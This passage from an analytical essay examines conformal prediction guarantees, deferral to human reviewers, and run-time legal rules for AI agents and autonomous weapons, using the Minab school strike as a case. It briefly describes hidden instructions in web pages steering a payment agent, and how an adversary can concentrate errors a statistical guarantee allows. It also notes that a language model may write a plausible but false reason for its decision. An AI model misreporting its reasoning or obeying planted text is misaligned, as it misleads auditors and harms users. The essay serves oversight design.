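### The choice of manipulations to guard against

Someone who relies on statistical guarantees can reasonably reply that designers can bound the worst case within a defined set of manipulations, as Gendler and colleagues did. Designers then don't need to predict which manipulation an attacker will choose, because the bound covers the most damaging one in that set. A reviewer of a new weapon could learn much more from such a bound than from the weapon's accuracy against undisguised targets.

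The reply works best when the defender can enforce the limits of the set. If an agent can pay only 20 approved accounts, hidden text can't direct money to a twenty-first, however it's worded. Rahman and colleagues describe security systems that apply this principle through firm rules on which data may influence a protected field. Such rules can stop untrusted text from choosing a recipient, and nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. The rules still depend on correctly identifying untrusted text, and the thief might persuade the user to approve a fraudulent account.

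*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies a similar idea to computer networks. According to the paper, earlier robust methods keep the same inputs and limit how far an attacker can shift the score. The paper instead looks for a score that is unaffected by the changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. The guarantee is then exact for those changes, but it fails if the attacker can alter something the designers treated as fixed.

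Often the defender can't enforce any limit on the adversary's changes. Designers tend to choose sets of changes that they can handle mathematically, such as small edits to pixels or a few inserted tokens. But a person hiding instructions in a web page can write a whole paragraph, and an army can cover a lorry with a frame shaped like a launcher. The proof doesn't apply to either case, and enlarging the set to include them may leave the system unable to act, as the news classifier nearly was after only five changed tokens.

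Some methods don't define a set. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that reaches a target coverage rate over a sequence of predictions even when an adversary supplies the data. But a guarantee about the overall rate lets the adversary choose where the errors fall. If the guarantee allows a 1 percent error rate over 10,000 payments, a thief could behave honestly in 9,900 small payments and steal the 100 largest.

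A commander who relies on a worst-case bound therefore has to work out what this enemy can do on this road. Intelligence about the enemy's equipment and recent tricks can help with that, but the calibration cases can't, because the designers had to decide which manipulations were possible before they could calculate the bound.

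## Combining a statistical guarantee with a check on each case

A commander assessing what an enemy can do on a particular road needs a judgment about that road as well as a calibrated threshold. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several designs that aim to provide both. Each combines a statistical guarantee, which can limit some kind of error on average, with a check of the individual case by a person, a machine or a fixed rule.

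### Finishing the assessment after launch

Some of an attacker's duties, such as the duty to weigh civilian harm, depend on which target an autonomous weapon picks after launch. Sari's three ways of meeting them divide the work differently:

| Design | What goes in | What decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the assessment to humans | Data from the weapon's sensors | A person | Slower attacks |
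| Automate the assessment | The same data | The weapon | Requires judgment that present AI systems lack |
| Disengage when civilian harm is possible | Signs of civilians or civilian objects | A rule fixed in advance | A much less useful weapon |

If humans go back to assessing each case, a guarantee can limit how many false reports reach them. A person who gets 2 lorries among every 100 reported rocket launchers has fewer to reject than one who gets 60. But someone who has seen 50 genuine launchers in a row may stop checking for lorries. The design also fails if the enemy jams the radio link, or if the launcher drives off before anyone answers.

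To calibrate a guarantee, designers need past cases with correct labels. For automated proportionality judgments, each label would have to record whether the harm was excessive. More data won't solve this problem, because experts disagree even about how to count a 10 percent chance that a family is at home. Designers could use the verdicts of a panel of officers as labels, but the guarantee would then show only that the weapon's decisions usually match the panel's.

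A rule for disengaging when people are nearby needs a simpler label, whether people were present, which testers can establish. Suppose conformal risk control sets the weapon's detector to miss people in at most 1 percent of the approaches where they are nearby. In 200 approaches, 50 of them with people nearby, the expected number of strikes close to undetected people is at most 0.5. If the detector also raises false alarms in 30 of the 150 approaches with nobody nearby, the weapon abandons about 80 attacks, 30 of them needlessly. This rule doesn't require weighing harm against advantage, but the weapon can react only to what its sensors detect, and a camera can't detect people inside a house.

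### Acting on some cases and deferring the rest

Software outside war often follows an *act-or-defer rule*. It acts alone when its output seems clear enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. CORA's guard does something similar when it stops a phone agent's action until the user confirms it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested such a rule on three language models that answer exam questions together. In each of four rounds, every model gives a probability for each possible answer, and after the first round it also receives a summary of the others' reasoning. The software averages the probabilities and uses split conformal prediction to keep every answer whose average is above a calibrated cut-off. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person gets the shortlist, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

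Agreement among the three models was a poor sign that they were right. They disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and on 469 of those they all ended up giving the same wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, the total was 586. A system that acts whenever the models agree would have acted on a wrong answer in all 586 cases.

The next table shows what the act-or-defer rule does after the last round, with a permitted miss rate of 5 percent:

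| Field | Wrong unanimous answers sent to a person | Correct unanimous answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 of 35 | 4 of 631 |
| Physics | 41 of 58 | 48 of 570 |
| Law | 158 of 162 | 330 of 344 |
| All eight fields | 480 of 586 | 1,097 of 3,434 |

The rule catches most of the wrong answers, but it also sends reviewers more than two correct answers for each wrong one. On law questions it sends them nearly every answer, because an answer needs a probability of only 0.3 percent, on average, to stay on the shortlist.

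In mathematics, an answer needs a score of at least 26 percent to stay on the list, and 31 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers would have gone ahead without a person seeing them. The threshold comes from past mathematics questions, on which the models were usually right when confident. A confident wrong answer passes because it gets the same kind of score as a confident right one. The threshold that decides which cases a person sees is therefore based on an average, and the cases it lets through include errors that nobody has checked.

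The guarantee doesn't limit errors among the single answers either. After the first round, only 1.5 percent of the law questions had one answer left. All of those answers were right in the test, but the guarantee would have held even if they had all been wrong, because it allows the right answer to be missing for 5 percent of all questions.

Wang and colleagues also tried letting the system act as soon as a single answer remained, a policy that the guarantee doesn't cover. In law, 90.0 percent of the answers this policy settled before the last round were correct, compared with 67.9 percent when the system acted on agreement. But it settled only 6.2 percent of the law questions by the end. In mathematics, it settled almost every question and was no more accurate.

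A much simpler rule, acting only when the top answer's average probability was at least 95 percent, did about as well. It sent 79.4 percent of the wrong unanimous answers to a person, along with 26.8 percent of the correct ones. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from deferring doubtful cases, rather than from the method used to identify them. Conformal prediction adds the shortlist and a guarantee about how often the shortlist contains the right answer.

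Deferral rules can also fail on rare cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compares such rules on 15 datasets, including a set of card payments of which 0.17 percent are fraudulent. With one threshold for all cases, coverage of the rare class fell below 1 percent on the most unbalanced data. If the software confidently labels a fraudulent payment legitimate, no reviewer sees it. Using a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

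Singh and colleagues include reviewers' mistakes in the cost of deferring. Suppose a review costs $5, a missed fraud costs $500, and reviewers miss one fraud in ten. Sending a fraudulent payment to a reviewer then has an expected cost of 5 + 0.1 × 500 = $55. But their formula for when reviews pay for themselves assumes reviewers are always right. It also concerns only a bank's total costs. If the bank owes each customer an assessment before it freezes an account, it still owes that assessment when reviews are too expensive on average.

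### What human reviewers add

Deferring a case helps only if the reviewer can notice what the software got wrong. *Conformal prediction sets*, the lists of possible answers that these methods produce, can help reviewers do this. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people did a difficult task with no help, with fixed-length lists, or with conformal lists, which are longer when the model is less certain. People made better decisions with the conformal lists, even though the researchers had matched both kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often.

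Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They point out that a list doesn't show how likely each item is, so its value depends on how the reader chooses among them. They also found applied papers that describe the guarantee as "personalized", as though it covered the single case. A doctor who believes this patient's list has a 95 percent chance of containing the right answer may stop looking too soon.

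One way to choose is to take the action whose worst outcome across the list is best. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that someone who knows only the list and wants protection against bad results should choose this way. If the list is "melanoma or mole", the doctor removes the spot, because an unnecessary scar is better than an untreated cancer. If it is "mole", the doctor leaves the spot alone. This protection also holds only on average, so a patient whose melanoma is missing from the list goes home untreated.

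Better accuracy shows that lists can support careful decisions, but a reviewer who always picks the most obvious item on a short list may score well without exercising independent judgment. If a reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the reviewer may not be reading them. Operators can test this by planting wrong recommendations. If the reviewer approves 45 of 50 planted errors, the review adds very little. A reviewer adds most by finding facts the software didn't have, for instance by asking the patient whether the spot has changed.

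Even an attentive reviewer may have little to judge. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers language-model agents that combine battlefield data. Such an agent might receive a radar reading of a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38, and conclude that both came from the same vehicle. If there were two vehicles, one of them a bus, an officer looking at the finished map would see only one vehicle. The agent has also decided which sensors to trust and what to search for next.

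Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use agents in this role in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, because human judgment there would have almost no effect. The display could instead keep the conflicting readings and mark them. That would help with conflicts the agent recognises as important, but showing every conflict would bring back the volume of data the agent was meant to reduce.

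### The pace of the Iran campaign

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much checking a fast campaign requires. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Within a month, the total had reached 13,000.

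Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it.

The 86 seconds are the average interval between strikes, not the time spent on each target. Staff can work in parallel, and many targets were on lists long before the war. But the pace determines how many reviewers an army needs. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, or a day's work for about 63 people. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time reviewers had was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

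### The school in Minab

One strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to publish its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not done so by late November, so accounts of the cause rest largely on unnamed officials.

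In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who maintain the target lists. The site was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US list for years. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. People normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they request a detailed computer comparison of images only if something looks wrong. On this account, more use of AI might have prevented the strike.

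The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed, but recorded this in a system with no link to the official target database. Nobody updated the database after several later reviews of the building, and the image in use was seven years old. US doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether staff carried it out for Minab.

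Reports in September attributed a larger role to AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays US reporting that Pentagon investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review also cited cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

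Accounts of what the AI did also differ. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, and reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to an analysis described in heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets.

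These accounts agree that the information was out of date but disagree about whether reliance on software kept people from noticing. The September reports make it harder to blame only the people who kept the lists. If those reports are right, staff relied on Maven for the check, which its maker did not consider part of Maven's function.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. Better accuracy would not have prevented the mistake about the school, because even perfect recognition of buildings in a seven-year-old image could not have revealed the later changes. If the school had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1 percent, which almost any statistical limit would allow.

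A check on this one target could have found the error. Albergotti mentions that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The building was stationary and the planners chose it in advance, so comparing a recent image with an old one seems to have been feasible. Repeating the review would have added little if each reviewer started from the same database entry.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. The statistics also depend on those checks, because a calibration set needs correct labels and an army that doesn't find out whom it hit has none.

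### Rules and records at run time

Operators can write some checks as rules that a program applies before every act. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes such a legal architecture for autonomous systems. A register would tie each AI system to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document with clauses that software can evaluate, would set out what the system may do. The software would evaluate those clauses for each act under the law in force at that moment, and the responsible party could revoke the system's authority.

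Some of these clauses are *deterministic*, meaning that the same facts always give the same answer. Spending limits and lists of approved accounts are examples, and every payment is checked against them. Other clauses, such as a rule against payments that harm the customer's interests, need software to interpret their meaning. The software can misinterpret them, and a bound on how often it does so again applies to the average.

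Even a deterministic rule depends on the facts it is given. A rule against striking schools would not have protected the children in Minab if the program had consulted a database that listed the site as a naval facility. A rule that blocked every strike without an image from the past 30 days might have done more, because someone would have had to obtain a new image or give a reason for going ahead. Such a rule needs no calibration data, but someone still has to examine the image properly.

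Fixed rules suit duties that people can spell out in advance. The proposal describes part of its approach as "judgment written in advance", and Lieblich objects to this when a duty calls for judgment about the individual case. The proposal lists drafting and military use among its limits, and empirical validation among its open questions.

The architecture also keeps *governance records*. To help anyone assess a decision, a record should include the facts the system used, their sources and age, the rule it applied, and the reason for the result. An entry for Minab with the date of the image would have given a reviewer a reason to stop. After a mistaken payment, a customer could check the record to see whether the agent had compared the account number with the invoice.

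Records can be misleading, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a decision it reached in some other way. An auditor can check for this with the kind of test Stewart proposes, by changing the fact that the record gives as the reason. If the recorded reason for approving a payment is that the account matched the invoice, the agent should refuse the payment when the account doesn't match.

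### Whether a machine's assessment can meet the duty

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine makes the assessment the duty requires when it examines the case, applies the rules, abstains if uncertain and records its reasons.

Those who say a machine's check on each case isn't enough usually start from who owes the duty. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessment, if necessary before launch. Sari cites Sadjad Soltanzadeh, who argues that people logically cannot delegate respect for legal norms to a machine, however capable it becomes. Sari also cites Damian Copeland, who points to words in the treaty such as "recognise" and "doubt", which seem to describe human thought. On this view, the machine's record is evidence for a person, who must still have time to read it and decide.

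Sari answers that attackers may leave the assessment to a sufficiently capable machine. He notes that the French wording of Article 57 is not limited to natural persons, and that the rule on doubt doesn't specify who or what must apply it.

The French text shows at most that the treaty leaves room for machines, so the purpose of each duty is a better guide than the wording. Verification exists to establish what the target is, and a machine that examines the object with good sensors and current information may do that better than a tired officer. Sari's answer is therefore fairly persuasive for verification. It is weaker for proportionality, where there are no agreed answers to test the machine against, and weaker still for a duty that exists partly out of respect for the individual, like a judge's duty to consider the person being sentenced. A defendant can reasonably want to be considered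 by someone who understands what prison would mean and could decide to show mercy.

The commander would still be responsible after accepting the machine's assessment. They would need good reason to trust it, and a population-level guarantee can supply part of that reason if the tests cover conditions like these. An operator who lets an agent pay a new account is in the same position. The agent's comparison of the account with the invoice may be enough if the customer is owed only a competent check. But if the customer is owed a person's decision, someone has to look at the payment, and it may be simplest to ask the customer.

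Under either answer, the record has to show that something examined the facts of this case. An entry with only a risk score of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.38 doesn't show that, because a guard that assigned scores at random could leave the same entry.
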